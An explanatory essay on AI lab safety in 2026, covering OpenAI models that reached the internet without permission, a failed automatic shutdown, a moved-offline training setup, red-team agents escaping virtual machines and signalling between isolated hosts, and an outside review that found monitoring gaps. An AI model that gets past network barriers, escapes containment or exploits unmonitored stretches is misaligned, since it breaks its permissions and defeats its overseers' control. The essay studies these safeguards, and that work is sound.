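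| 1 October | Frontier RL resumes |
| 9 October | Anthropic ends live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes its offline copy of the web |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its safeguards for each stage, from training to release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the most serious level in the company's risk framework. The largest planned RL run remained on hold while OpenAI tested smaller ones. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

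The improvements held for only about a month. On 20 September, a research model that was not supposed to have internet access found a gap in the network filters during an information-search task and used it to question a public chatbot, as Kahn describes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

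Although the September incident did less damage than the Hugging Face attack, it is more relevant to WebGPT. The model was working on an ordinary research question, not a hacking task, and it broke a rule to get help. Hilton's bright line would have permitted the task, because finding information does not require changing anything in the world. As with the forged Wikipedia source, the goal was harmless, but the model pursued it in an unwanted way.

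OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment methods. That is a sensible precaution if training had reinforced the habit, because closing the network gap would not remove the habit from the model's weights.

### Training on an offline copy

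OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how its models now practise on pages that the company has collected and indexed in advance, instead of on the live web. The models can search, browse and use web applications in this offline environment, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (yam News, 2026). OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and said the restriction would stay until better safeguards existed.

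If the isolation holds, the copy removes most of the dangers that critics raised in 2021 and 2022. Clicking a "delete" link in a stored page does not affect the original site, and a false edit cannot reach Wikipedia's readers. Shopping sites cannot turn the model's searches into public pages, and outside servers cannot receive private data through the URLs it requests. Developers can also find and remove leaked test answers from the copy, which they cannot do on other people's websites. RL may still reward bad habits, but those habits do less harm in the copy than on the live web.

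The policy is close to Habryka's narrower demand of 2022, since customers can still use released models that browse. OpenAI justifies treating models in development differently by noting that they may not have finished their safety and alignment training. World of Bits had recorded websites nine years earlier to make experiments repeatable, and OpenAI adopted the idea on a much larger scale for safety.

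However, an offline copy alone would not have prevented either incident. In both July and September, the models had no permission to use the internet but reached it anyway. The first message board was on one of OpenAI's internal services, so agents could have shared notes there even if they had read only stored web pages. An offline copy removes permitted access, but only the barriers around it can stop a model from gaining access without permission.

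These barriers are incomplete because, Constantin reports, OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. The company therefore had teams of its strongest models attack a separate copy of the research system. It gave them the source code and settings, and in some tests it assumed that an agent had already taken control of its host machine. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short fragments of text that models read and write. Some escaped from the small virtual machines meant to contain them, and others passed signals between machines that should have been isolated from each other.

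OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and concluded that they had discovered no easy way out that its monitors would miss. It still expects future models to find flaws that it does not know about. This assessment is more cautious than the 2021 claim of "very low" risk and has much more testing behind it.

### What the copy costs

Kurfürst (2026), in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI laboratories had until recently considered offline development almost unworkable. OpenAI nevertheless moved all its frontier training offline within about three months of disclosing the Hugging Face incident. Hilton had thought restrictions heavy enough to help would hinder research too much to be justified. OpenAI's delays suggest he was right about the burden, but the company eventually decided the restrictions were justified.

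The most obvious drawback of training on offline copies is that they go out of date. OpenAI can collect new pages regularly, but the released model will still use the current web for the first time while working for users.

Missing pages are a harder problem, because they affect what the model learns. If the copy contains each page that a session needs with probability q, and the session needs k pages, the chance that all of them are there is

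q^k

assuming that the gaps are independent. With 98% coverage and 40 pages, this is about 45%, so more than half of the sessions would run into a missing page. With 99.9% coverage it rises to about 96%. When a page is missing, a good search strategy can earn a low score through no fault of the model, and training may teach it to prefer well-known sites that the copy is sure to include. OpenAI can choose tasks whose pages it has already stored, but the model then gets less practice with obscure sources.

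Offline copies of interactive sites have the same limits as the recordings in World of Bits, unless someone builds software that responds when the model fills in a form. More realistic practice has to come from better simulations or from carefully limited trials on the live web after the main training.

### Who has to prove what

In 2026 OpenAI added some of the detail missing from the WebGPT team's rising burden of proof. It now requires monitoring in all RL training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra it extended the requirement to every use with tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are detailed arguments backed by evidence.

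OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* then set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which had taken hours in September.

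OpenAI still decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, although it has let outsiders examine some of it. METR and Redwood Research staff spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. According to yam News's summary of their findings, some monitors did not check an agent until it handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could go unchecked for a long time. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its main defences and extended the monitoring, but METR had not evaluated those changes when it published its findings in October. Under the terms of the review, OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive from the public version.
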